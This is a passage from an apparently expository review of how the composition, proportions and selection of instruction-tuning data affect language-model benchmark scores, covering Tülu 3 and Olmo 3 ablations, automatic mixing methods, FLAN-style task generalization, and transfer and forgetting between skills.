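After settling on a mix, Lambert and colleagues retrained the 8-billion-parameter model four times, leaving out a different part each time. They used twelve benchmarks, seven of which appear in the table below. MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions. In HumanEval+, the model writes short Python programs that must pass a set of tests. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and MATH contains competition problems. IFEval uses a program to check whether answers follow instructions, such as to write a certain number of paragraphs. In AlpacaEval, an AI judge compares the model's answers to everyday requests with a reference model's, and the score is the model's win rate, adjusted for length. The safety score averages six tests.

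| Training data | MMLU | HumanEval+ | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mix | 62.1 | 81.4 | 76.2 | 31.5 | 72.8 | 12.4 | 93.1 |
| Without safety data | 62.0 | 79.6 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 71.0 | 12.4 | 74.7 |
| Without WildChat | 61.0 | 80.7 | 75.8 | 31.8 | 70.1 | 7.5 | 95.2 |
| Without persona-generated prompts | 62.4 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 30.1 | 53.6 | 13.5 | 93.9 |
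| Without mathematics | 62.2 | 80.5 | 64.1 | 23.5 | 70.6 | 12.0 | 93.5 |

Without the safety data, the safety score fell by 18.4 points to 74.7, while none of the other eleven scores changed by more than 1.9. Lambert and colleagues conclude that safety data are largely independent of the rest of the mix. But 74.7 is still well above the 43.5 and 47.8 that Llama 3 models scored after training on two other open mixes, so the rest of the Tülu 3 mix either teaches some caution or erodes it less than those mixes do.

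Removing WildChat cut the AlpacaEval score by about two fifths and slightly lowered most other scores, but the safety score rose to 95.2. Conversations with real users appear particularly useful for everyday requests. WildChat may also contain borderline requests that GPT-4 answered helpfully, which would make the tuned model more likely to comply, but Lambert and colleagues did not test this explanation.

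Removing the persona-generated prompts lowered the IFEval score from 72.8 to 53.6, the largest fall. These prompts included 29,980 exercises in precise instruction following, only 3.2% of the full mix. Lambert and colleagues based the exercises on IFEval's 25 types of constraint, so the benchmark measures much the same constraints the model was trained on. Results for Olmo 3 suggest that the skill is narrower than IFEval alone indicates. After SFT, the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model scored 81.7 on IFEval but 27.4 on IFBench, a similar test that Olmo 3's developers did not use during development. IFBench may be harder, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap.

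Removing all the mathematics data lowered the GSM8K score by 12.1 points and the MATH score by 8.0, with little effect on other benchmarks. The model still solved nearly two thirds of the GSM8K problems, which is consistent with the earlier evidence that much of this ability comes from pretraining.

### Adding data to a small base

Ettinger and colleagues ran two sets of addition tests, both on versions of the older OLMo 2. The tests for the reasoning version started with 100,000 examples from an extended version of OpenThoughts3, a collection of mathematics, code and science problems with worked solutions. The tests for Instruct started with 100,000 examples from an updated version of OLMo 2's general mix. The table shows HumanEval+ and IFEval scores for the additions that both sets share.

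| Data added to the base | HumanEval+, reasoning base | IFEval, reasoning base | HumanEval+, general base | IFEval, general base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.4 | 35.7 | 23.2 | 61.7 |
| Precise instruction following | 25.0 | 70.4 | 14.6 | 74.1 |
| WildChat (with a smaller chat collection on the reasoning base) | 28.7 | 48.8 | 23.2 | 59.7 |
| Safety | 31.7 | 40.9 | 14.0 | 56.0 |
| Multilingual chat | 30.5 | 39.6 | 21.3 | 60.3 |

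Instruction-following data nearly doubled the reasoning base's IFEval score but lowered its HumanEval+ code score from 35.4 to 25.0. On the general base, the same kind of data produced a smaller gain and a similar loss. HumanEval+ has only 164 problems, so these losses amount to 17 and 14 problems. Each loss is only about twice the expected error when comparing two models on so few problems, but chance is a less likely explanation because the score fell on both bases.

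The effect of adding data depends heavily on what the base mix already contains. Safety data, WildChat and multilingual chat each raised IFEval scores on the reasoning base but lowered them on the general base. A model trained only on worked solutions has little practice with ordinary requests, so almost any chat data can help. The general base already includes such practice, and adding other kinds of data makes it a smaller share of training. Every addition to the general base except the instruction-following data lowered IFEval scores.

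Adding mathematics data to the general base raised MATH from 6.6 to 14.2 and GSM8K from 30.1 to 39.7, but IFEval dropped to 54.0. Adding WildChat raised AlpacaEval from 5.8 to 19.2 without changing the code score. Unexpectedly, instruction-following data raised GSM8K to 42.2, more than the mathematics data did. The model may have become better at reasoning, or it may only have learned to give answers in the form the test expects. The scores are consistent with either explanation.

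Even within a category, the source matters, so a result for one code dataset may not hold for code data in general. Ettinger and colleagues replaced the code in the reasoning base with code from an NVIDIA dataset, and the HumanEval+ score fell from 35.4 to 22.6. When they used a dataset of Python algorithms instead, the score was 30.5.

### Why removal and addition can disagree

Removing safety data and adding them suggest different effects on benchmark scores. When Lambert and colleagues removed safety data from Tülu 3, HumanEval+ and IFEval scores each fell by 1.8 points, which suggests that safety data don't lower scores on these tests. When Ettinger and colleagues added safety data to the general base, HumanEval+ fell by 9.2 points and IFEval by 5.7, which suggests that safety data lower them substantially.

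The two kinds of test measure different quantities. Let $f(S)$ be a model's score after training on a set of examples $S$. For a candidate dataset $k$, a full mix $M$ that contains it and a small base $B$ that does not, the effects are

$$\Delta_{\text{removal}} = f(M) - f(M \setminus k) \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{addition}} = f(B \cup k) - f(B)$$

Here $M \setminus k$ is the mix without dataset $k$, and $B \cup k$ is the base with $k$ added. The two effects are guaranteed to be equal only if $k$ contributes the same amount whatever else the model trains on.

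Overlap between datasets is one reason this fails. The persona-generated prompts in Tülu 3 include 219,940 mathematics problems, about two thirds of the category. Removing them lowered MATH by 1.4 points and raised GSM8K by 0.6. (Lambert and colleagues list GSM8K among the scores that fell, but their table shows the slight rise.) Removing the remaining third as well lowered GSM8K by 12.1 points, so the first test alone understates how much mathematics data matter. The other mathematics datasets evidently covered most of what the persona-generated problems taught. The same problems would probably have looked very valuable if they had been added to a base with little mathematics.

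Addition tests can also use different proportions from a full mix. Safety prompts are 12% of the Tülu 3 mix, but a category added at the full 100,000 examples makes up half of the training set in an Olmo 3 addition test. A harmful effect that is large at 50% may be negligible at 12%. The tests also change the length of training. Leaving out mathematics removes more than a third of Tülu 3's examples, and when Lambert and colleagues trained on random portions of the mix, the average score kept rising up to the full amount. Some of the drop in score in a removal test may therefore come from training on less data overall.

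Finally, the two projects scored code differently. Tülu 3 counted a problem as solved if any of ten attempts passed, whereas Olmo 3 measured how often single attempts passed. A model that sometimes refuses a programming request or puts the code in the wrong format loses points on single attempts, but can easily pass once in ten. This could explain part of the disagreement over safety data.

A developer deciding whether to drop a dataset from a finished mix needs a removal test. An addition test is better for finding out whether a dataset can teach a skill at all, and which other skills it might weaken.

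### Differences too small to read

Two training runs on the same data give slightly different models because a random seed determines the order of the examples. Lambert and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with five seeds and got average scores from 59.8 to 60.1. Three runs of the 70-billion-parameter model ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. That 2.6-point range is wider than the largest change in average score in any removal test, which was 2.1 points. Comparing mixes with one run each could therefore rank them wrongly at the larger size, though one run seems adequate for comparing averages at the smaller size.

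Scores on individual benchmarks vary more than an average of twelve. If they vary independently, the spread of the five averages implies a standard deviation of about 0.45 points for a typical benchmark, so two runs would have to differ by more than roughly 1.3 points to stand out from chance. Ettinger and colleagues ran each test three times on the same models and found standard deviations of 0.2 for MMLU, 0.5 for HumanEval+, 0.9 for IFEval and 1.2 for AlpacaEval. These figures exclude variation from retraining. By that measure, changes of less than about 2.5 points on IFEval or 3.5 on AlpacaEval are hard to interpret.

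The main losses in the removal tests, including the 4.9-point fall on AlpacaEval, are well above these thresholds, but most other changes are not. The small losses on code and instruction following without safety data could be real or due to chance, and so could the gain in mathematics. The 2.1-point rise in safety without WildChat is borderline. It is larger than the rises of 0.4 and 0.8 points after removing mathematics and persona-generated prompts, but it rests on one comparison.

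In other training set-ups, scores can vary much more with the seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that changing the seed moved scores about twice as much as the usual sampling error of 3.4 points for a test with 1,000 questions. Safety scores also vary with the seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), a Llama model with 1 billion parameters had harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82 when trained on the same ordinary instruction data with different seeds.

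### Setting proportions automatically

Tülu 3 draws on 19 datasets. Even with only three possible amounts of each, there would be more than a billion mixes to compare, so developers have looked for shortcuts. For example, *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on different mixes, fitting a curve to the effect of each data category, and using the curves to choose the proportions.

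Selecting training data for one skill can lead to lower scores on another. In *NebulaExp-8B* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model scored 42.5 on a competition mathematics test and 20.4 on a programming test when data selection favoured mathematics. With the selection that worked best for code, it scored 28.3 and 25.2. The developers attribute this conflict to the model's limited size and leave open whether it occurs in larger models.

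Shin, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *DYNAMIXSFT*, avoid choosing a target score. Their method adjusts the proportions during training according to how quickly the model is learning from each dataset:

1. To fill a batch, the software repeatedly picks a dataset according to the current probabilities and takes a random example from it. It then trains the model on the batch as usual.
2. Every 50 steps, it takes a separate batch from each dataset, makes a trial update to the model, and measures the fraction by which the loss on that batch falls. This fraction is the dataset's reward, and the software discards the trial update.
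3. It rescales the rewards to a common range and adds them to a running average for each dataset, in which the old value has a weight of 0.95 and the new reward 0.05.
4. It uses the running averages to set new probabilities, and training continues.

The probability of picking dataset $k$ is

$$p_k = (1-\gamma)\,\frac{p_k^{(0)} e^{\beta Q_k}}{\sum_j p_j^{(0)} e^{\beta Q_j}} + \frac{\gamma}{K}$$

Here $p_k^{(0)}$ is the dataset's share of the original mix, $Q_k$ is its running average reward and $K$ is the number of datasets. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly rewards affect the choice. At $\beta = 5$, the value for the 8-billion-parameter model, if one dataset's average reward is 0.2 higher than another's, its weight relative to the other is multiplied by about 2.7. The constant $\gamma$, set to 0.3, splits 30% of the picks equally among all datasets, so that none disappears.

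That equal split makes the model see examples from tiny datasets far more often. One of the 19 datasets in Tülu 3 has 24 prompts with fixed, handwritten answers, which the developers repeated to make 240 examples, about 0.03% of the mix. With these settings, at least 1.6% of the picks would come from that dataset. In training as long as two passes through the mix, the model would see each prompt more than 1,200 times, instead of 20 times with the original proportions.

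On the Tülu 3 mix, the average over ten benchmarks rose from 31.4 with the original proportions to 33.1 for a 1-billion-parameter model, and from 61.6 to 63.1 for an 8-billion-parameter model. Part of the larger model's gain may come from different training settings, because its baseline scores are identical to those Lambert and colleagues published for their own model, which they trained with a different learning rate. The smaller model's results don't have this problem.

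The method still depends on the original proportions. On the older Tülu 2 mix, the 1-billion-parameter model averaged 27.7 with the full method, 26.7 with the original proportions held fixed, and 25.9 when Shin and colleagues removed those proportions from the formula. The automatic adjustment therefore improved a mix that people had designed, but used alone it did worse than that mix.

Shin and colleagues estimate that the method requires 12.7% more computation. This counts one forward pass (computing the model's predictions) per dataset at each adjustment, but a trial update also requires computing how to change the parameters. If the software carries out every trial update in full and then measures the loss again, the extra computation would be closer to 50%. The method could also reduce the share of safety examples once the model stops learning quickly from them, but the evaluation includes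 no safety benchmark, so the published scores would not show any effect on refusals.

Djuhera and colleagues selected individual examples instead of adjusting proportions. They combined Tülu 3's data with SmolTalk, an open mix of about 1.04 million examples, 70% of them multi-turn. They used Llama 3.3 70B to label each example's task and rate the quality of the request and the answer. In a trial on about a tenth of the data, keeping only the best-rated examples made the models worse at coding and following instructions, because the filter had removed too many examples of certain tasks. Restoring about 3,000 slightly lower-rated examples from those tasks recovered much of the lost coding performance, but instruction following improved only in the smaller of the two models tested.

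The full version, TuluTalk, has 808,000 examples, 14% fewer than Tülu 3 and 23% fewer than SmolTalk. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 51.6 after training on it, compared with 51.4 for SmolTalk and 50.3 for Tülu 3. The lead over SmolTalk is too small to mean much alone, but TuluTalk also came first on each of the four other base models tested. This is reasonable evidence that careful selection can shrink a mix without making it worse, and weaker evidence that it improves the model.

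### When proportions seem not to matter

Zeng and Mai (2026), in *A Unified Moral-Value Dataset for Instruction Tuning*, found that the proportions of the training mix had almost no effect on general performance. They converted three datasets of moral judgments into requests and answers, mixed them with Tülu 3's data in different ratios, and trained the 1.7-billion-parameter base version of Qwen3 on each mix. Average scores on ten general benchmarks were between 70.8 and 71.2 at every ratio, even for the model trained only on moral judgments, compared with 68.5 for the base model. Zeng and Mai conclude that for a model this small, the main benefit comes from instruction tuning itself, and the composition of the data matters comparatively little.

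The choice of benchmarks limits this conclusion. All ten are multiple-choice tests on subjects such as science, general knowledge and common sense. None requires the model to write a program, obey a length limit or decline a request.

Zeng and Mai found a larger difference in their other test. They asked each model how far it agreed with a value and then which of two actions it would take, to see whether its replies were consistent. The base model and the model trained only on moral judgments could not produce answers in the required format, but every model trained on a mix that included Tülu 3 data could. Among those models, the consistency score varied only from 0.838 to 0.852 and was highest at 10% moral data. With one training run per ratio, that difference is too small to identify a best proportion.

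The Tülu 3 removal tests show a similar contrast between kinds of benchmark. Scores on MMLU, which is also multiple-choice, stayed between 61.0 and 62.4 whichever part of the mix was removed, while IFEval scores ranged from 53.6 to 72.8.

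## General examples and performance on unseen tasks

Users ask for many things that the training data does not cover. Developers train on a broad collection of general examples partly in the hope that the model will handle these requests too. From 2021, researchers tested this by training models on some types of task and scoring them on others.

### The held-out-task test

Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021), in *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, sorted 62 existing research datasets into 12 clusters by type of task, such as translation, sentiment analysis and reading comprehension. For each dataset, they wrote ten templates that turn an entry into a request. To test performance on a cluster, they trained a model on the other clusters and then gave it requests from the one left out zero-shot, meaning without worked examples in the prompt.

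Holding out a whole cluster of datasets is stricter than testing a model on new questions from a dataset it trained on, where it could rely on that dataset's style and labels. Wei and colleagues also removed clusters from training if they were too similar to the one being tested. For example, they removed the datasets about whether two sentences mean the same thing before testing whether a model could judge if one sentence follows from another. They acknowledge that sorting datasets into clusters is partly subjective.

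The resulting model, FLAN, had 137 billion parameters. On OpenBookQA, a question-answering dataset, it averaged 77.4% across templates, compared with 41.8% for its base model. With the best template for each dataset, it beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets. Tuning helped much less on tasks that already amounted to continuing text. FLAN beat its base model on only three of seven tests of common sense and pronoun resolution, many of which were phrased as unfinished passages.

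### From 62 datasets to 1,836 tasks

Three larger efforts followed. Sanh, Webson and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, trained T0, a much smaller model than FLAN, and withheld four types of task. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Super-NaturalInstructions*, gathered 1,616 tasks from 88 contributors and trained a model called Tk-Instruct. Google also scaled the FLAN approach to 1,836 tasks in 2022, with models as large as the 540-billion-parameter PaLM. Longpre, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *The Flan Collection*, then tested the parts of that approach on smaller models, mainly the 3-billion-parameter version of Flan-T5.

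| Model | Training tasks | Parameters | Main result on unseen tasks | Where gains stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN | Up to 62 datasets in 12 clusters | 137 billion | Beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets | Not within seven clusters, but models of 8 billion or fewer got worse |
| T0 | 39 datasets of 8 types | 11 billion | Matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets | Not within 55 datasets |
| Tk-Instruct | 757 English tasks | 11 billion | Scored 62.0 for overlap with reference answers (InstructGPT: 52.1) | At 64 examples per task, but not within 757 tasks |
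| Flan-T5 | 1,836 tasks | 3 billion in most tests | Scored 50.3 on MMLU (best earlier collection: 46.1) | Near 200 tasks for trained tasks, but not within 1,836 for unseen ones |

These counts are only roughly comparable because each project defined a task differently. The projects also differed in what they counted as an unseen task. Longpre and colleagues tested on MMLU's exam questions, which were new to the model, but their training data included many other question-answering examples.

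Wang and colleagues and Longpre and colleagues both found that scores on unseen tasks rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of training tasks:

$$S(n) \approx a + b\log_2 n$$

Here $S(n)$ is the score after training on $n$ tasks, $a$ and $b$ are constants, and $b$ is the gain from each doubling of $n$. Going from 400 to 800 tasks therefore helps about as much as going from 50 to 100. Adding tasks can partly make up for a smaller model. On Wang and colleagues' test, a smaller T5 model trained on 757 tasks scored 48.0, while a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 128 tasks scored 48.4. These curves don't separate the effect of having more tasks from the effect of the particular tasks added.

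More examples of the same tasks were much less useful. Wang and colleagues found that performance levelled off at 64 examples per task, or about 48,000 in total. In Longpre and colleagues' tests, scores on the trained tasks peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, probably because each task made up a smaller share of the training. Scores for larger models peaked at a higher number of tasks and declined less.

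In FLAN, tuning lowered scores on unseen tasks for models of 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion parameters, but raised them for models of 68 and 137 billion. Wei and colleagues suggested that learning about 40 tasks might use up a small model's capacity. Later results make this unlikely to be a general limit. Sanh and colleagues improved a 3-billion-parameter model on unseen tasks, and Longpre and colleagues' model of that size kept improving as the number of tasks increased to 1,836. Sanh and colleagues offered two possible reasons for the difference, but did not test either. Their base model had learned to fill gaps in text before it learned to continue it, and their templates were more varied.

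### What kind of variety helps

A collection can be diverse in its types of task, the wording of its requests, their topics or the form of the answers. Larger collections tend to be more diverse in all of these ways, but some experiments changed one at a time.

Wei and colleagues kept seven clusters fixed and varied the number of datasets in each. Using up to four datasets per cluster instead of one improved performance on unseen clusters by almost 10%. Using ten templates per dataset instead of one made almost no difference. Sanh and colleagues, however, found that varied wording helped. When they raised the number of templates per dataset from one to an average of 5.7, the median score rose on 8 of 11 unseen datasets, and scores varied less between differently worded prompts on 7.

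The templates may explain the disagreement. Sanh and colleagues collected theirs from 36 contributors, whom they encouraged to be creative. One template presents the user as an administrator of the website Quora who wants to know whether two posts contain the same question and can be merged. Ten paraphrases of a short instruction may add much less variety than templates like this. Adding datasets had a different effect in their experiments, raising the median on all five of the unseen datasets they checked but not reliably making the model less sensitive to wording.

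Performance also depends on whether the test prompts have the same format as the training prompts. Wang and colleagues trained one model on prompts that defined each task and another on prompts that gave a single worked example instead. The model trained on definitions scored 45.0 when tested with definitions and 31.1 with an example alone. The model trained on examples scored 43.9 with an example and 22.1 with definitions. A model trained on prompts with a definition and two examples did well with either format, scoring 42.1 with definitions alone and 44.5 with one example.

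A familiar format can contribute a lot to a model's success on unseen tasks. T0 did well in its developers' tests, but in Wang and colleagues' format it scored 32.3, barely above the 30.2 of its untuned base model. Familiarity probably also explains part of Tk-Instruct's lead over InstructGPT, since only Tk-Instruct had trained on the test's format.

Input inversion is the closest test for the form of answers. It swaps the two halves of an example, so the model is given an answer and has to write the question. This creates new tasks from the same data. When Longpre and colleagues left out the inverted examples, the MMLU score fell from 50.3 to 41.7, the largest drop from removing any one part of their method. The score on trained tasks stayed at 73.8.

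None of these experiments varied only the topics. The closest evidence comes from data selection methods that group similar examples and take some from each group.

### Where general examples come from

Converted academic datasets cover many clearly defined tasks, usually with reference answers that researchers have checked. They teach a model to produce exactly the output an instruction specifies. Wang and colleagues note that their collection is skewed towards English and short answers, so it provides little practice in writing essays or long explanations.

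Human writers can supply those longer answers, as they did for InstructGPT and part of LIMA, but this is expensive. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) used human writing more cheaply by taking existing web text as answers, having a model write an instruction to fit each one, and having the model select the best pairs. After two rounds, their LLaMA model beat every other LLaMA-based model on the Alpaca leaderboard that had not learned from another model's answers. Because the web text was not written in reply to the instructions, many pairs are likely to fit badly before selection.

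Logs of real conversations show what people ask for. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) gave people free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to record their conversations, and collected a million. The prompts were more varied and covered more languages than those in the other conversation datasets they examined. This fits the Tülu 3 removal test, in which performance on everyday chat fell most when WildChat was removed.

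User logs also contain a lot that developers may not want. *WildChat* describes many potentially toxic requests. *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026) excluded attempts to get around the chatbot's restrictions, sexual content, requests too ambiguous to classify and conversations that ended in an immediate refusal. Some of the traffic does not look like conversation. In preparing a later version of WildChat, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) removed 677,000 conversations that came from 3,099 internet addresses, more than 200 per address. It also left out everything from September 2024 onwards because of sudden spikes in activity. The answers are only as good as the chatbot that wrote them, which was GPT-3.5 for about three quarters of WildChat's original million conversations.

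Model-generated collections avoid the cost of human writers and the mess of user logs. *Self-Instruct* (2022) introduced a widely copied method:

1. People write a small set of tasks, 175 in the original work.
2. A base model sees some of them and writes new instructions, with inputs where needed and answers.
3. Software removes poor or repetitive results and adds the rest to the pool.
4. The process repeats, and the model then trains on the finished collection.

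A model can learn to follow instructions by training on its own answers, but it can't gain facts it lacks, and it may learn any mistakes that pass the filter. Alpaca, an early open chat model, used the method to write requests but took the answers from OpenAI's text-davinci-003. To reduce repetition, another weakness of the method, *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) has the model list topics first, removes duplicates and then asks for instructions on each topic.

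Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, directly compared user logs with generated data by training two base models on random sets of 10,000 examples from WildChat and from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of over a million mostly generated examples. Qwen2 7B averaged 59.2 with WildChat and 58.1 with OpenHermes over five random sets and six scores, and Llama 3 8B averaged 53.4 and 53.0. Xia and colleagues had expected the cleaner OpenHermes data to do better. However, the WildChat sets contained roughly three times as much text, because WildChat examples average 1,142 tokens and OpenHermes examples 354.

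### Choosing examples from a large pool

With a million examples available, it seems wasteful to pick at random. Xia and colleagues tested six methods of choosing 10,000 examples without help from a stronger model. Four score each example individually. One of these, Instruction-Following Difficulty (IFD), compares how well a model predicts the answer with and without the request:

$$\text{IFD} = \frac{\text{average loss per answer token, given the request}}{\text{average loss per answer token, without the request}}$$

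A high value means the request barely helps the model predict the answer, which the method treats as a sign of a difficult and useful example. Another method, cross-entropy selection, picks the examples with the highest total loss.

The other two methods measure the diversity of the whole set. DiverseEvol represents examples as points in space, placing similar ones close together, and looks for the candidate farthest from everything already chosen:

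$$\arg\max_{i}\,\min_{j \in P}\, d(x_i, x_j)$$

$P$ is the set chosen so far and $d$ is the distance between two examples. ZIP uses file compression instead. Repetitive text compresses well, so ZIP builds a set that compresses as little as possible.

Six methods, each tested on two base models and two pools, gave 24 results to compare with the five random sets. Five beat the best random set, and ten did worse than the worst one. Random selection would give about four of each on average. Xia and colleagues also report that no method was significantly better than random selection. That test is weak evidence, because it pools benchmarks whose scores differ by tens of points, and that spread could easily hide a small improvement.

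The methods that score individual examples often failed because they favoured examples of a certain length. IFD chose very short instructions, averaging 42 tokens in OpenHermes, and cross-entropy selection chose long answers to simple requests. Qwen2 tuned on the OpenHermes examples chosen by cross-entropy scored 55.0 on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, compared with 72.4 before any tuning and more than 81 with each of the random sets.

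Xia and colleagues then grouped similar examples into clusters and applied the scores within each cluster. Qwen2's GSM8K score with cross-entropy selection recovered to 81.1. Clustering improved the average in six of eight cases, but none of the results beat the average for random sets. Clustering seems to have restored the variety that random selection already provides. Djuhera and colleagues' quality filter caused a similar loss of variety, cutting requests for information to 12% of the mix, from 25% in Tülu 3 and 20% in SmolTalk.

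Another approach is to favour answers close to what the model would write itself. Cross-entropy selection does roughly the reverse, since it selects text to which the model assigns low probability. It performed poorly on OpenHermes, but this doesn't show that familiar answers are better, because total loss rises with length and the method therefore also favours longer answers. On WildChat, it did about as well as random selection or slightly better.

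Selection can work on a larger scale. In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (2025), random selection beat all but two of the methods tested, but the best method, RDS+, beat random selection at every size. Training on 326,000 examples chosen by RDS+, about 6% of the pool, gave an average score of 50.8, compared with 50.9 for the whole pool. Training on more than a million chosen examples did better than training on the whole pool. Because scoring the pool takes computation, RDS+ was more efficient than training on additional random examples only when selecting about 326,000 examples or more.

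### When more examples stop helping

Xia and colleagues also trained on each full pool. Across the two models and two pools, the random sets of 10,000 examples achieved between 70% and 89% of the full pool's improvement over the base model. For Llama 3 on OpenHermes, about two thirds of the remaining improvement came from GSM8K, where the score rose from 57.2 with 10,000 examples to 73.2 with the full million. The extra examples therefore mostly improved skill in mathematics, which OpenHermes covers extensively. This agrees with the steady gains in mathematics that Dong and colleagues found.

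Every model that Xia and colleagues tuned scored lower than its base model on MMLU, a test of knowledge, usually by one to three points. The Flan collection raised the MMLU scores of older T5 models, probably because those models had more to learn about how to answer such questions. Xia and colleagues' base models were newer, and their MMLU prompts included five worked examples that showed the format.

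Further training on general examples can also make an instruction-tuned model worse. In *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning*, Li, Zhang and Ye (2026) trained two such models on 10,000 random conversations from Baize, a general chat dataset. On TopDial, a test of goal-directed conversation, an AI judge's rating of Llama 3 8B fell from 7.12 to 6.58 out of ten, and its rating of Qwen3 8B fell from 7.71 to 7.15. Their selection method chose conversations that were typical of their topic but unlike those already selected, then filtered out any that were repetitive or drifted off topic. With 10,000 conversations chosen this way, Llama 3 kept its original rating and Qwen3 fell only to 7.32. Training on random conversations improved both models' results on the two other tests, except for a slight drop for Llama 3 on one of them.

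## Task-specific examples and transfer between tasks

Adding mathematics problems to a training mix raises mathematics scores, as in the Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 experiments. It can also make a model better or worse at writing code, chatting or following instructions. Researchers call this effect of one task on another transfer. Developers need to know about it because a dataset that improves its own task may do more harm than good overall.

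### Mathematics, code and chat in one mix

In their LLaMA experiments, Dong and colleagues found that chat ability appears after about 1,000 examples, while mathematics keeps improving as examples are added. They also tested whether the skills interfere with each other. The training data were about 110,000 worked solutions to school mathematics problems, 20,000 coding exercises and 86,000 examples from users' conversations with ChatGPT and other chatbots. They took the same fraction of each dataset, from 1/256 to all of it, and trained models either on one dataset or on all three combined. They measured mathematics with GSM8K, coding with HumanEval, and chat with MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 grades answers out of ten.

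| Model and test | Alone, 1/256 of data | Mixed, 1/256 of data | Alone, all data | Mixed, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GSM8K | 12.7 | 14.8 | 49.1 | 47.5 |
| 7B, HumanEval | 5.5 | 11.4 | 18.4 | 14.6 |
| 7B, MT-Bench | 4.0 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 5.8 |
| 33B, GSM8K | 29.2 | 36.5 | 57.9 | 56.7 |
| 33B, HumanEval | 14.0 | 17.7 | 26.8 | 18.9 |
| 33B, MT-Bench | 2.3 | 4.6 | 6.6 | 6.1 |

Mixing raised every score when data were scarce but lowered them all when data were plentiful. For mathematics in the 7-billion-parameter model, the effect reversed between 1,720 and 6,883 mathematics examples.

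Mixing may help with small amounts of data simply because the extra examples teach the model to answer requests at all. At 1/256 of the data, the code-only model trained on 78 examples, while the mixed model trained on 844. With the full data, the harm from mixing is mostly small, except in coding, where the 33-billion-parameter model solved about 13 fewer of HumanEval's 164 problems. That result is uneven, since the same model scored 26.8 when it trained on 1/16 of the mixed data.

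Dong and colleagues then varied the proportions. They first kept all the mathematics and code data and cut the chat data from 86,060 examples to 336. The 7-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score stayed between 47.2 and 48.5, while its MT-Bench score fell from 5.76 to 4.69. When they kept all the chat data and cut the mathematics and code data to 1/256 of the full amount, the MT-Bench score stayed between 5.76 and 5.84 and the GSM8K score fell to 16.5. Dong and colleagues conclude that the number of examples for a skill matters more than their share of the mix. The conclusion is less secure for larger models, because mixing barely changed the 7-billion-parameter model's chat score but lowered the 33-billion-parameter model's by more than half a point.

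Coding scores varied with the proportions of the training mix, and Dong and colleagues suspected that code in the chat data was the cause. They removed every conversation about code or mathematics, which left 63,000 chat examples. For the smaller model trained on the full mix, this raised the HumanEval score from 14.6 to 17.7 and the GSM8K score from 47.5 to 49.1, close to the results of training on each skill alone. The coding gain was only five problems, but it suggests that datasets conflict most when they contain different kinds of answers to similar requests.

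*Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests on 24 pairs of tasks. The more two tasks relied on the same components of a model, the more training on one harmed performance on the other. Freezing the shared components during training recovered part of the lost performance.

### Training in sequence

Teaching a model one skill at a time to avoid conflict between skills can cause catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model trains on new data that do not exercise them. Dong and colleagues trained models on code, then mathematics, then chat. The 7-billion-parameter model's final GSM8K score was 31.4, compared with 49.1 after training on mathematics alone.

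Each ability was strongest when its dataset came last in training. When mathematics came last, the GSM8K score reached 48.2, but the MT-Bench score fell to 4.7 or below. When code came last, the MT-Bench score fell to 3.8 or below, so the model had lost much of its ability to chat.

The remedy that Dong and colleagues propose has two stages:

1. Train on all the mathematics and code.
2. Train on all the chat data, with a small random sample of the mathematics and code mixed in.

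| Training | GSM8K, 7B | HumanEval, 7B | MT-Bench, 7B | GSM8K, 33B | HumanEval, 33B | MT-Bench, 33B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything mixed | 47.5 | 14.6 | 5.76 | 56.7 | 18.9 | 6.07 |
| Code, then mathematics, then chat | 31.4 | 15.9 | 5.72 | 47.3 | 24.8 | 6.73 |
| Code and mathematics, then chat | 32.6 | 15.2 | 6.02 | 44.2 | 24.4 | 6.43 |
| Two stages with a 1/256 sample | 41.9 | 17.7 | 6.08 | 56.4 | 25.0 | 6.73 |

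The sample in the second stage contained 430 mathematics examples and 78 coding examples, about 0.6% of that stage. The larger model scored 12 points higher on GSM8K with this sample than after the same training sequence without it. The model probably still had the skill, and the sample kept it accessible. The sample is unlikely to have retaught the skill, because training on 430 mathematics examples alone raised the smaller base model's score only to 12.7.

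Including a larger sample of the specialised data in the second stage preserves more mathematical ability but weakens chat somewhat. With a quarter of that data, the smaller model scored 48.4 on GSM8K and 5.69 on MT-Bench. For the larger model, even the smallest sample gave almost the same mathematics score as mixing all the data, and better chat and coding scores.

### A map of which tasks help which

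The three datasets in these experiments differ in topic, length and authorship as well as in the skill they teach, so it is hard to say which difference causes a conflict. Siboni and Rostami (2026), in *A Helps B While B Hurts A*, kept the content roughly the same and varied the type of task. They took 110 research papers on the control of movement and its disorders, and had OpenAI's GPT-5-mini turn passages into eight kinds of exercise:

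- filling in a blank
- multiple choice with one right answer
- multiple choice with several right answers
- matching terms to definitions
- giving definitions
- explaining causes
- answering multi-hop questions, which require combining two pieces of evidence
- critiquing a study's methods

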